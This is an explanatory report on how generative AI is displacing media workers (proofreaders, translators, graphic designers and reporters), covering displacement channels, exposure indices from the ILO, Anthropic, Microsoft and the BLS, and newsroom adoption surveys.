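# Job losses from generative AI among media workers: proofreaders, translators, graphic designers and reporters

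## What it means for a media worker to lose a job to AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. It reached the general public in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Publishers and broadcasters have since used it to correct copy, translate articles, make illustrations and draft stories, work that proofreaders, translators, graphic designers and reporters used to do with much less help from machines. Many news organisations have cut staff over the same years. People dispute how far the software explains the cuts, partly because they use "losing a job to AI" to describe quite different events. A magazine may replace its proofreaders with a program. A website may dismiss reporters whose work no program does, because readers now get AI-generated answers from a search engine and no longer visit the site.

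### What the four occupations do

Proofreaders read a text just before publication and mark errors in spelling, grammar, punctuation and layout. Book publishers tend to hire freelancers for this. Newspapers once kept proofreaders on staff, but many long ago passed the work to sub-editors (the people who cut, check and headline articles) or to reporters. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' job description *News Analysts, Reporters, and Journalists* lists reviewing articles for accuracy, style and grammar among the ordinary duties. Reporters also research, build up contacts, interview, write, and update stories as facts come in, and they do much of this work away from a desk.

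Translators work with written language, and interpreters with speech or sign. Nearly all translators already use software, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*. This includes translation memories, which are databases that bring up sentences a translator has already translated, and machine translation, which produces a full draft for the translator to correct. Correcting these drafts is called post-editing, and it usually earns a lower rate per word than translating from scratch. Graphic designers make logos, illustrations and page layouts, and revise them until the client or art director is satisfied, according to Truity's careers page *Graphic Designer*. Most of them work outside the media.

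In the US, most jobs in reporting, design and translation are staff jobs. Self-employed people held 16% of the 49,300 reporting jobs in 2024 and 28% of the 73,900 interpreting and translating jobs in 2025. Two careers pages give the self-employed share for designers as 19% of about 265,000 jobs in 2021 (Truity) and 23% (MyFuture's *Graphic Designers*). The translation figure is a poor guide to publishing because the Bureau counts translators together with interpreters, many of whom work for hospitals, schools and government, while people who translate books are nearly always freelance. In the media, roughly speaking, reporters and newspaper designers are mostly staff, and translators and book proofreaders are mostly freelance.

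Freelancers' losses are harder to measure than staff job losses. Redundancy notices, and perhaps union files, record a reporter who loses a staff job, but not a translator whose client stops sending work. The Bureau's median wage for translators, $60,170 in May 2025, also leaves out the self-employed.

### A decline older than generative AI

News employment was shrinking for decades before 2022. The number of full-time editorial staff on US daily newspapers peaked at 56,900 in 1989 and had fallen 27% by 2010, to roughly 41,500, according to Pew Research Center figures in Vault's *industry outlook*, a careers guide. The main cause was the loss of print advertising, which had provided most of newspapers' income. Advertisers moved to websites and then to the big online platforms, which could sell them a larger audience for less. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Journalism*, from the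 United Nations information centre UNRIC, attributes the decline to falling advertising and subscriptions and the dominance of digital platforms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also cites consolidation, in which companies merge and then share staff and stories between titles. It expects US reporting jobs to fall another 4% between 2024 and 2034, and its explanation of that forecast cites advertising and mergers but not AI. So some of the cuts of the past few years would have happened without AI.

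### Exposure, substitution, augmentation, displacement

Exposure is the extent to which generative AI could do or speed up a job's tasks. Researchers score it by occupation, and a high score is not a forecast of job loss. Substitution means that AI does a task in place of a person, as when a program transcribes an interview that the reporter would otherwise have typed out. Augmentation means that AI helps a person who stays in charge of the task, as when a designer asks an image generator for twenty rough ideas and then draws the cover.

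Displacement is the loss of a job, paid assignments or a job opening because AI does the work or makes it unprofitable. It differs from substitution, in which AI takes over a task, and either can happen without the other. A reporter who no longer has to transcribe interviews may spend the extra hour calling sources, and nobody loses work. Conversely, a publisher can dismiss people whose tasks AI doesn't do, if AI has taken away the revenue that paid them.

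### Four channels of displacement

The most familiar way to lose a job to AI is replacement, in which an employer gives tasks to software and dismisses the people who did them. If a magazine with four proofreaders buys a correction tool and keeps one proofreader to check its results, it has replaced three people. Clear cases are hard to find in public announcements. *Telegraph cuts up to 100 jobs* (Brooker, 2026) reports that the Telegraph, a British daily, announced up to 100 job cuts in October 2026 and cited an ambition to become a "global, AI-powered" business. That ambition is weak evidence of replacement, because it doesn't show that software now does the work of the people who lost their jobs. The same doubt applies to the US newspaper chain McClatchy, where some papers lost as much as 30% of their staff months after a push to adopt AI, according to *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide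 Months After Controversial Push to AI* (Patton, 2026).

Freelancers lose work in a different way, as clients buy fewer or cheaper assignments. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports that demand for skills AI easily replaces, such as writing and translation, fell by 20–50% on online labour markets, where clients post piecework for anyone to bid on. Much of this work is short and standard, so the range probably overstates the fall in demand for, say, literary translators with long-standing publishers.

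Lower-paid assignments do less visible damage. For example, a translator might charge 10 cents a word for a 3,000-word article and need eight hours, which comes to $37.50 an hour. The client now sends a machine draft and offers 5 cents a word for post-editing. Correcting the draft takes 30% less time, 5.6 hours, but the fee has halved, so the translator earns about $27 an hour. These numbers are invented, but the squeeze is a common complaint. The translator keeps the client but loses the translation assignment and gets a smaller one instead.

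A third channel is attrition, in which employers dismiss nobody but do not fill posts when people leave. It can shrink an occupation fast when turnover is high, as it is in reporting. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 4,100 openings a year for US reporters over the decade to 2034, all to replace people who retire or change occupation. That is about 8% of all the jobs. The projected decline is 1,900 jobs over the decade, or 190 a year. If employers decided that AI let them do without one in twenty of the replacements, about 205 a year, the rate of decline would roughly double, and unions would have no announcement to contest.

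Beginners bear most of these losses, because the posts left unfilled are often junior ones. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, US companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of people aged 22 to 25 by 13%, while effects in Denmark were below 1%. Both findings cover the whole economy rather than media work alone, and the difference between them suggests that a figure from one country may not apply in another.

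The fourth channel is a loss of visitors to publishers' sites. Search engines used to send people to publishers' pages, where advertisements or subscription offers earned money. Google now places AI Overviews, short machine-written answers, above many of its links, and chatbots answer questions without a visit to the source. Publishers lose page views and revenue, then cut staff. Business Insider, a US news site that belongs to the German group Axel Springer, cut about a quarter of its staff on 2 December 2026. *Business Insider layoffs* (Roush, 2026) reprints a memo in which the site's chief executive, Christian Baesler, told employees that search and social platforms sent less reliable traffic and that "AI answers more and more questions directly".

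In Business Insider's third round of layoffs in 2026, the newsroom lost a smaller share of its jobs than other departments did (Katz, 2026, *Business Insider Hit With 3rd Round of Layoffs This Year*). That pattern fits a company short of income better than one whose software can now write the articles. The previous chief executive had already warned, when the site cut 21% of its staff in May 2025, that 70% of the business was sensitive to swings in traffic (Stanciuc, 2026, *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff*).

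Future, a British magazine and website publisher, offers a similar case. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Fresh redundancies at Future as tech brands hurt by AI Overviews* that the company announced redundancies in October 2026, and that the UK audience of its technology site Tom's Guide was 55% smaller than before AI Overviews launched. This comparison cannot separate the effect of AI Overviews from other changes over the same period, but a fall of that size is hard to attribute to ordinary variation. Job losses of this kind depend little on whether AI can do a reporter's own work. A court reporter, whose work no chatbot does, can lose a job because the site's gadget reviews stopped drawing visitors.

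### The headcount arithmetic

For the channels where AI does the work, one piece of arithmetic governs how many people an employer needs:

jobs = output × hours per item ÷ hours per worker

Take a desk that produces 700 items a week at two hours each. That is 1,400 hours, and at 35 hours a week it takes 40 people. If AI cuts the time per item by 30%, to 1.4 hours, the same 700 items take 980 hours, which is 28 people. To keep all 40 busy the desk would have to produce 1,000 items, 43% more than before. The required rise is always larger than the cut, because it starts from a smaller base. For a cut of *s* it is *s* ÷ (1 − *s*), and it climbs steeply:

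| Cut in hours per item | Jobs left at the same output | Extra output needed to keep 40 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 11% |
| 20% | 32 | 25% |
| 30% | 28 | 43% |
| 50% | 20 | 100% |

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report productivity gains of roughly 20–60% in controlled experiments and 15–30% in field experiments, where people use the tools in their actual jobs. If those gains mean output per hour, a 30% cut in hours is equivalent to a 43% gain, which is well inside the range from controlled experiments but above the field range. The field results correspond to cuts of about 13–23%. Tools have improved since those experiments, so these figures may now be too low. But a tool rarely affects the whole job. If it halves the time for tasks that make up 40% of the work, hours per item fall by only 20%, and checking the machine's output reduces that saving.

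Two other terms in the formula can also change. The employer can shorten the working week from 35 hours to 24.5 and keep all 40 people on the desk, though someone has to decide who pays for the lost hours. Or editors can keep the time spent on each item the same and ask for better work. Employers in financial trouble seldom do either.

### When output might rise enough

Output can rise by 43% if the work gets cheaper and customers buy much more of it. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If wages are the whole cost of an item and the employer passes on the whole saving, the price falls 30%. An elasticity of 1 is then enough to keep jobs steady, because customers spend the same total as before and that total pays for the same number of hours. If wages are only half of the cost, the price falls by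 just 15%, but sales must still rise 43% to keep jobs steady, so the elasticity has to be about 2.2. If the employer keeps the saving as profit, the price does not fall and there is no reason for sales to rise.

Translation has the best prospects of the four occupations on this test. Companies leave enormous amounts of text, such as manuals, product pages and old catalogues, in one language because translating it costs too much. When the price falls, some of it becomes worth translating. Design may have similar unmet demand among small businesses that never hired a designer, although those are also the customers most likely to use an image generator themselves.

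The outlook for news looks much worse. Much of it is free to read online, so making articles cheaper to produce doesn't lower the price for readers, and one article can serve a million people as well as a thousand. Demand is limited by the time people have to read, so a site that publishes 43% more stories mostly spreads the same attention over more of them. Publishers could reach new readers, for instance by covering towns that have lost their paper, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics allows that growing demand for online news may offset some of the losses. But recent decisions by large publishers point the other way. Reach, a British newspaper group, proposed in September 2026 to cut a further 160 editorial jobs and close three local sites, Kent Live, Aberdeen Live and Galway Beo, according to *Reach to cut editorial team by further 160 jobs* (Tobitt, 2026). Closing these sites suggests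 that Reach doesn't see unmet demand for local news.

### An exposed job that has lasted

Translation shows that an occupation can be exposed to automation without disappearing. Free machine translation has been online since the 2000s, and few occupations have faced direct competition from software for so long. Yet interpreting and translating jobs in the United States rose from 58,400 in 2010, according to an earlier edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*, to 78,300 in 2023, according to the language-industry news site Slator. They fell to 73,900 in 2025, still 27% above 2010, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 75,400 for 2035. Lower prices led clients to have more text translated, and they still wanted a person to be responsible for the result.

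The example has limits. In 2010 the Bureau expected 83,000 jobs by 2020, but later counts never reached that level. The total also includes interpreters, and most of the demand the Bureau expects, from sources such as a more diverse population and video calls in sign language, is for interpreting, so written translation alone has probably done worse.

Media workers who keep their jobs may also see their pay rise or fall. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that a technology that takes over the less expert part of a job can raise wages, provided it also expands demand for the specialists who do the rest. One that makes the expert part available to more people lowers wages. Machine drafts can have either effect. A pharmaceutical company may use them for the routine pages of a leaflet and pay a medical translator well for the dosage section. A travel site may cut its rate because anyone with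 passable French can now produce a usable hotel description.

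## How to score which media jobs are most exposed

Whether machine drafts raise or lower a translator's pay depends partly on how much of the job a machine can do. Researchers generally estimate this by splitting each occupation into tasks, scoring the tasks and combining the scores. Three sets of scores are the most useful for media work. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, built its index from judgements of what generative AI could do. Anthropic and Microsoft analysed how people use their chatbots, Claude and Copilot.

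### How the ILO scores a task

The ILO published its exposure index in May 2025 as Working Paper 140, *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025). The index starts from Poland's official list of occupations because that list describes work in far more detail than the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO-08), which most countries can match to their own statistics. The Polish list has 29,753 tasks, about ten times as many as ISCO-08.

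From this list they drew a representative sample of 2,861 tasks for a survey of 1,640 employed people in Poland. Each person rated 35 tasks from their own broad occupational group on a scale from 0 (generative AI has no potential to automate the task) to 100 (full potential). The researchers removed 105 people who mostly answered "don't know", which left 52,558 ratings, about 18 per task.

The raters knew less about the tasks than this design suggests. The groups are so broad that "professionals" includes engineers and doctors as well as translators, journalists and designers. For 91.5% of the tasks, no rater reported doing anything similar at work. Half of the respondents had never used generative AI, and another quarter used it only a few times a year.

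Experts from the ILO, the Polish labour ministry and NASK, a Polish state research institute, then reviewed 608 of the tasks. The ILO chose these experts for their knowledge of labour markets rather than of AI. They saw each task's average survey score, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and either kept it or entered their own. They lowered most scores for manual work, and the score for welding fell from 0.43 to 0.05. For office and professional work, they raised some scores and lowered others. The score for drawing up a household budget, for example, rose from 0.37 to 0.64.

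To settle the differences, the researchers used two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini Flash 1.5. Each model received both scores for a task and had to propose a final one with a written reason. The researchers wrote in the prompt that the survey group had practical knowledge of the work and the experts had more theoretical knowledge, so that the models would not automatically favor the experts' scores. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.96, and the researchers averaged them. Record-keeping on children's classes, for example, scored 0.16 in the survey and 0.43 from the experts, and its final score was 0.30. The other 2,253 tasks had no expert score, so the models adjusted their survey scores based on similar tasks that the experts had reviewed.

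Finally, the researchers gave the 2,861 scored tasks as examples to a language model, which scored all 3,265 tasks in ISCO-08. When they held back a fifth of the examples as a test, the model's scores differed from the agreed ones by 0.05 to 0.07 on average. They checked 364 tasks by hand because their scores had changed a lot since the ILO's first index in 2023. The published scores for journalists or translators are therefore mostly a model's estimates based on human ratings of similar work, and few of the people who gave those ratings had done the job.

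### From task scores to gradients

For each occupation, Gmyrek and colleagues calculate the mean of its task scores and their standard deviation (SD), which measures how far the scores typically lie from the mean. A small SD means that AI could do all the tasks to about the same degree. The two numbers decide which of four "gradients" of exposure an occupation falls in:

| Gradient | Mean | Second condition |
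|---|---|---|
| 4 (highest) | 0.6 or more | mean minus SD is at least 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 to below 0.6 | mean plus SD is at least 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 to below 0.5 | mean plus SD is at least 0.5 |
| 1 | below 0.4 | mean plus SD is at least 0.5 |

Occupations that miss all four count as minimally exposed or not exposed. The media jobs come out as follows:

| Occupation in ISCO-08 | Mean | SD | Mean plus SD | Gradient |
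|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translators, interpreters and other linguists (2643) | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 3 |
| Authors and related writers | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 3 |
| Journalists | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 3 |
| Coding, proofreading and related clerks | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 3 |
| Graphic and multimedia designers | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 2 |
| Announcers | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 2 |
| Photographers | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 1 |

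Journalists fall in gradient 3 because their mean score, 0.54, lies between 0.5 and 0.6. The second condition makes no difference to them, since any mean of 0.5 or more meets it. Designers, with a mean of 0.49, miss gradient 3 by 0.01. Their mean plus SD is 0.58, which puts them in gradient 2 rather than the minimally exposed group. Photographers have a mean of 0.39 and an SD of 0.12, and the total of 0.51 is just enough for gradient 1. Chemists have the same mean but an SD of 0.10, so they count as minimally exposed.

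Translators have the highest mean of any occupation outside gradient 4. Only 13 occupations rank above them, most of them clerical, and the average for all occupations is 0.29. With their SD of 0.11, translators would need a mean of 0.61 to enter gradient 4, because 0.60 minus 0.11 is only 0.49. (Read literally, the rule would leave an occupation with a mean of 0.60 and an SD of 0.11 outside every gradient. No listed occupation is in that position.)

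Small gaps in this table mean little. ISCO-08 lists seven or eight tasks per occupation on average. If designers have eight and the score for one rises by 0.1, their mean rises by a little over 0.01, which is enough to move them into gradient 3 with journalists. A ministry that gave retraining money only to gradients 3 and 4 would therefore exclude designers because of a difference within the measurement error.

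### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic published a different measure, observed exposure, in March 2026. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) examine which tasks people already do with AI at work. They start from O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of about 800 occupations, and use task ratings from an earlier study by Eloundou and colleagues. A task is rated 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise.

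They then compare these ratings with records of how people used Claude in August and November 2025. A task counts as covered only if AI could in theory speed it up and it appears often enough in work-related use. Automated use, in which Claude does the task, gets full weight, and augmentative use gets half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

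Suppose a worker spends 50% of the week on a task that people hand over to Claude entirely, 30% on a task that people do together with Claude, and 20% on a task that never appears in the records. The score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65, or 65%.

Computer programmers score highest on the Anthropic measure, at 75%, and data entry keyers score 67%, while 30% of US workers score zero. The report focuses on these extremes and on broad groups of occupations, so readers have to look up the scores for translators or reporters in Anthropic's online data file.

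The group averages are a rough guide at best. Euronews (2026) lists 19.2% for arts and media, compared with 35.8% for computing and mathematics and 34.3% for office and administrative work. The US classification puts proofreaders in the office group, and translators, reporters and graphic designers in the arts and media group with actors, musicians and athletes, who presumably pull its average down.

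Figures from June 2026 show how the half weight for augmentative use affects media work. They come from an update to Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The update gives "translate this document" as an example of an automated request, so translation done that way would earn full weight. But only 42% of the conversations that produced translations were for work, and observed exposure leaves out the rest. For blog posts and articles, the work share was 81%. The typical chat that produced an article went through 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical session that produced one in Claude Code, a tool that carries out longer jobs by itself, contained a single human prompt. The same article might therefore earn half weight in chat and full weight in Claude Code, so writers' scores could rise as people move from one to the other.

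According to Massenkoff and McCrory, occupations keep nearly the same ranking under other reasonable choices of weights. The source of the data is still a limitation, because Claude is one product among several and programmers use it far more than other workers do. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users for the June update, people's estimates of the share of their tasks that AI could do alone were consistently higher than the observed exposure of their occupation. Frequent AI users are probably better informed about this than the public but also more enthusiastic, so the true figure may lie between their estimates and the observed one.

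### What Microsoft counts

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, studied 200,000 anonymised US conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, from January to September 2024. They used GPT-4o to match each conversation to a list of 332 work activities, such as writing commercial material or responding to customer inquiries. They did this twice, once for what the user wanted to do and once for what the chatbot did. The "AI applicability score" of an occupation is the average of the two results, each worked out like this:

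score = sum over the occupation's activities of (covered × completion × scope × weight)

"Covered" is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use and 0 otherwise. Completion is the share of conversations in which Copilot finished the user's task, and scope is the share in which it showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. The weight reflects how important the activity is in the occupation. Translators score 0.49, which is their average coverage of 0.980 × completion of 0.883 × scope of 0.568. In other occupations, the product of the averages is only close to the score, because the formula multiplies the three values separately for each activity.

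| Occupation | Coverage | Completion | Scope | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 0.980 | 0.883 | 0.568 | 0.492 | 1 |
| Writers and authors | 0.850 | 0.841 | 0.603 | 0.454 | 3 |
| News analysts, reporters and journalists | 0.815 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.383 | 11 |
| Proofreaders and copy markers | 0.911 | 0.860 | 0.486 | 0.369 | 15 |
| Editors | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.537 | 0.367 | 16 |

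Proofreaders have higher coverage than reporters but a lower score. People bring almost all of a proofreader's activities to Copilot, and it finishes most of what they ask for, but it handles a smaller part of each activity than it does for reporters.

Graphic designers are missing from the table because their score is much lower. They rank in the top 3% of occupations on coverage alone, but drop to the middle of the list once Tomlinson and colleagues add completion and scope, because Copilot often failed at visual work in 2024. The researchers note that newer tools may do better.

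These scores count AI use by anyone, not only by people in the occupation, so a student who asks for a translated paragraph raises the translators' score. The absolute numbers also depend heavily on the rule that an activity must make up 0.05% of use to count. With a threshold of 1%, almost no US workers would have half of their work covered, and at 0.01% almost all would. The order of occupations hardly changes with the threshold, so the ranks are more reliable than any percentage.

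### What 2026 has added

Microsoft researchers have since applied the same score to M365 Copilot Chat, the workplace version. In *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), information-work occupations score 40% or more and physical ones 25% or less. In the 2024 data, the highest-scoring group, computing and mathematics, scored 29%. The rise reflects both better models and a change in users, since office workers use the tool for different things than the public does.

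In August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sorted all 831 occupations in its employment projections into four categories of AI exposure: low, moderate, high and very high. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines five sources, including scores from Anthropic and Microsoft. BLS ranks the occupations from 0 to 1 on each source. It then takes two median ranks for each occupation, one across the three sources that rate what AI could do and one across the two that track what people use it for, and groups occupations with similar pairs of medians. According to TechInformed, 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, are in the very high category. BLS publishes each occupation's category in a data file, so it is the easiest score for a US union officer to look up and cite.

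The Bureau's measure is less up to date than its publication date suggests. The Bureau states that the three sources on what AI could do assume abilities from mid-2023 or earlier, and that most of its five sources leave out image and video generation. Both limits probably make graphic designers look less exposed than they are. The categories are also relative, so a "very high" rating describes an occupation's exposure only in comparison with others.

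### Where the scores go wrong

The ILO's score for proofreaders is the least reliable of the four because ISCO-08 groups them with coding clerks, who convert information such as survey answers into standard codes. The group's mean score is 0.51, but its SD of 0.20 is about twice that of the other three jobs, so some tasks score far above the mean and others far below. If half of the tasks had one score and half another, the two scores would be 0.71 and 0.31, and the mean would not show which half was proofreading. The ILO also publishes scores for single tasks, and a chart by Gmyrek in *Occupational exposure to Generative AI* breaks occupations down by task. For proofreaders, the task scores are a better source than the average. Translators have a milder version of the same problem, since both the ILO and Microsoft group them with interpreters.

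All of these scores also come from old models. The ILO's arbiters were GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5, and newer models far surpass both. Their high agreement shows that the method is consistent, but both could make the same mistakes about what AI can do, because they had similar knowledge and were given the same pair of human scores. A new round would not raise every score. Between 2023 and 2025 the ILO lowered its scores for many clerical jobs, because two years of practice had shown that tasks such as taking meeting notes, which had scored as high as 0.9, still needed considerable human effort. The scores for translators rose over the same period.

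Another weakness of the ILO index is that it counts every task equally, because neither ISCO-08 nor the Polish list records how much time each takes. Suppose a reporter spends 20 hours a week out reporting, 10 hours drafting and 5 hours transcribing, and these tasks have AI exposure scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. The plain average is 0.5, but the average weighted by hours is 10 ÷ 35, or 0.29. A union branch can do this calculation for its own members with a week of timesheets, and the result will probably be more useful than any published figure.

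Even a well-weighted average can hide the one task that keeps a person employed. The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb make this argument in *O-Ring Automation* (2025), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In some kinds of work, one bad part ruins the whole, so the quality of the result is closer to the product of the parts than to their sum. Suppose a news story depends on four tasks, and AI would do three of them at a quality of 0.9 and the fourth, an interview, at 0.2. The average is 0.73, which looks like high exposure. But multiplying the four scores gives only 0.15, so a story produced entirely by AI would be nearly worthless.

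If the reporter keeps the interview and hands the other tasks to AI, the quality of the story doesn't fall, and the reporter can spend the saved hours on better interviews. Massenkoff and McCrory note that effects on employment might appear only once AI has made some inroads into every task. The reporter's protection would then end rather suddenly, when AI becomes good enough at the last task. It also depends on buyers who care about the quality of the whole story, since a site that fills its pages with rewritten press releases doesn't need the interview.

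Massenkoff and McCrory summarise a related finding by Hampole and colleagues, based on data on US companies, that higher average exposure lowers the demand for workers. The effect can be weaker where the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, probably because people can move their time to the other tasks. By this argument, if two jobs have the same mean, the one with the larger SD is safer. The argument doesn't apply to proofreaders, because their SD of 0.20 comes from pooling them with coding clerks, whose tasks they can't move to.

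Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticise exposure measures for leaving out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine whether and how fast employers adopt the technology. Gmyrek and colleagues give the example that few viewers may want an avatar to present the evening news, even if software could do it.

### Ranking the four jobs

The ILO and Microsoft scores rank the four jobs in the same order: translators, reporters, proofreaders, graphic designers. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both groups of researchers used GPT-4o and data from before the recent improvements in image generation. Allowing for the problems above, a better order is translators, proofreaders, graphic designers, reporters.

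Translators are the most exposed of these media workers by a clear margin. The ILO scores them 0.59, against 0.54 for journalists, and Microsoft ranks them first of all occupations. Both sources group translators with interpreters, whose work is often face to face, so the score for written translation alone is probably higher.

Proofreaders should rank above reporters for exposure, although both published scores put them slightly below. The gaps are only 0.03 at the ILO and 0.014 at Microsoft, and the ILO's figure also covers coding clerks. Proofreaders work almost entirely on text that is already on a screen, so their job is less likely to include a task like interviewing, which AI does badly and the rest of a reporter's job depends on. The main evidence against this ranking is Microsoft's finding that Copilot could handle only part of each of a proofreader's activities. That was in 2024,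 and better models tend to remove this kind of limit.

The order of designers and reporters is much less certain. Designers have the lower score in both sources, and ranking them above reporters depends on the assumption that image generators can now do much of the work that Copilot failed at in 2024. An art director can test this by giving a current image generator the desk's last twenty commissions and counting how many results are good enough to publish. If only two or three are, reporters should go back above designers.

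Reporters rank last in exposure because they do much of their work away from a desk and because their stories often depend on something only a person can get, such as a source's trust. Reporters who mainly rewrite agency copy are probably about as exposed as translators. None of the scores counts the loss of visitors to publishers' sites, so reporters may not have the safest jobs of the four.

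## Which tasks AI has taken over in each of the four jobs

Exposure scores estimate what AI could do in a job, but publishers and journalists decide which tasks to give it. The most detailed evidence on their choices comes from *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, a survey by the Reuters Institute at Oxford University. Between August and November 2024, the researchers asked a broadly representative sample of 1,004 UK journalists how often they used AI for each of 31 tasks. They found that 56% used AI at work at least once a week and 16% had never used it.

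| Task | UK journalists who used AI for it at least monthly | Whose work it usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription and captioning | 49% | Reporters |
| Translation | 33% | Translators |
| Grammar checking and copy-editing | 30% | Proofreaders, sub-editors |
| Story research | 22% | Reporters |
| Parts of articles, such as headlines | 16% | Reporters, sub-editors |
| Fact-checking and verification | 12% | Reporters, proofreaders |
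| First drafts of articles | 10% | Reporters |
| Still images | 6% | Designers, photographers |

These percentages count the journalists who use AI for a task and don't measure how much of the task AI does. A reporter who runs one foreign press release a month through a translation program is part of the 33%, though the paper may never have paid a translator for such work. The survey also counted older rule-based software as AI. But the answers are two years old, and far more of the journalists expected their outlet's use of AI to rise than to fall, so today's figures are almost certainly higher.

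Among the journalists surveyed, 34% had seen their main news outlet use AI for transcription, 17% for translation and 16% for copy-editing. These figures are well below those for personal use, so many journalists had apparently taken up the tools themselves. This makes the change hard for a union to negotiate over, since management never announced it.

Surveys of other groups produced different results. The Thomson Reuters Foundation surveyed more than 200 journalists in over 70 countries at the end of 2024. More than 80% used AI tools and nearly half used them every day. But all the respondents had attended the foundation's training programmes, and people who seek out training are probably keener on new tools than their colleagues. *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds* (Mayhew, July 2026) reported that journalists were still resisting AI, based on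 a global survey by the consultancy FT Strategies and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA. FT Strategies advises publishers on change, so it has some interest in finding resistance.

### Proofreaders

A proofreader makes corrections and raises queries. Corrections fix errors of language and layout, departures from house style (a publication's own rules, such as whether to write "per cent" or "%") and inconsistencies, such as a character called Catherine on page 3 and Katherine on page 190. Queries flag problems the proofreader can't settle alone, where the text may be factually wrong, legally risky or senseless.

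AI now corrects much of the copy. In the UK survey, 14% of journalists used it every day for grammar checking and copy-editing, the highest daily figure for any of the 31 tasks. According to Digiday, Reuters journalists can ask a database built from the agency's style guide how to spell words such as the Ukrainian president's name, which Reuters writes as "Zelenskiy". An experienced sub-editor used to answer such questions.

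Reuters staff have also built a tool for editing German copy, according to the newsletter News Machines. They made it on OpenArena, an internal platform where any journalist can write, test and share instructions for the main commercial AI models. In one year, 1,500 of the agency's 2,600 journalists sent the platform more than 600,000 requests. That is about eight a week each, so the average user does most of the work without it.

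Few newspapers still employ proofreaders, so in newsrooms AI tools mostly change the work of reporters and sub-editors. In book publishing, they threaten proofreaders' jobs directly. A publisher that used to pay for two proofreads can run a program first and pay for one.

People still handle proofreading queries, though AI is starting to take on some of this work. For example, the invented sentence "The murderer, James Hall, will stand trial in May" is spelled correctly, but Hall hasn't been convicted, and printing it could lead to a libel claim or, in Britain, a prosecution for contempt of court. A current chatbot would probably flag the problem if asked to look for legal risks. The publisher still needs a person to decide whether to change the wording or call a lawyer, because the publisher would pay any damages.

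Chatbots do worse with facts that vary by date or place. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found that several models gave a single answer for the whole UK where the rules differ between its four nations, and that some presented outdated information as current. Proofreaders query such errors. For example, an article might state that prescriptions are free "in the UK", when they are free in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland but not in England, where most of the population lives.

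In November 2025, the Pakistani daily Dawn printed a business story on car sales that still contained a chatbot's offer to write a "snappier" version for the front page. Someone had used AI to edit the story, against the paper's rules, and nobody caught the leftover text before the page went to press. Dawn apologized, removed the text online and opened an investigation, while photographs of the page spread on social media. AI editing can add errors to a clean text, so a human proofread is most useful after the last AI edit. A paper that drops that proofread to save money loses the check that would have caught this mistake.

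### Translators

A translator reads the original, researches terms, writes a draft, revises it, and asks the author or client about anything unclear. Software now writes the draft in much of the industry. *The status of post-editing in the language industry* cites the European Language Industry Survey, which found that more than 30% of translation businesses used machine translation in 2023, 40% in 2024 and over 50% in 2025.

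At Reuters, AI now does part of the checking as well. More than 100 of the agency's translators use CheckMATE, a generative AI tool that improves machine translations in French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Korean, Chinese and Japanese, according to Ramachandran, the agency's chief technology officer, in *The tools that keep Reuters journalists*. Ramachandran says that when the tool flags an error, translators judge whether the fix keeps the right register and tone. The agency also sells AI tools to other newsrooms, so this account is partly promotional. Still, it describes software that both drafts the translation and proposes corrections, which leaves the translator less to do than ordinary post-editing does.

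Book publishing has been slower to change, but the French arm of the romance publisher Harlequin has begun moving to machine translation. In *Bradage de la traduction* (2025), a protest by the French union SUD Culture, the union describes how translators got phone calls one after another telling them that their current contracts would be their last. An outside agency, Fluent Planet, is to run the novels through machine translation and hire freelancers to post-edit the result. The union believes this is the first time a French publisher has done so on a large scale. The union is an interested party, but the arrangement it describes is a clear case of replacement, since the publisher stops buying translation and buys a cheaper service for the same books.

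Human translators keep work where mistakes have serious consequences, as in legal and medical texts, or where readers value the wording itself, as in literary fiction, jokes and advertising slogans. *The landscape for linguists in 2026* (2026), from Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL), lists human judgement, cultural understanding and quality checks as common ground among the institute's members. It also notes that AI improved much faster than expected over the previous year, including in Arabic and Chinese. Translators outside the big European languages therefore have less protection than they did.

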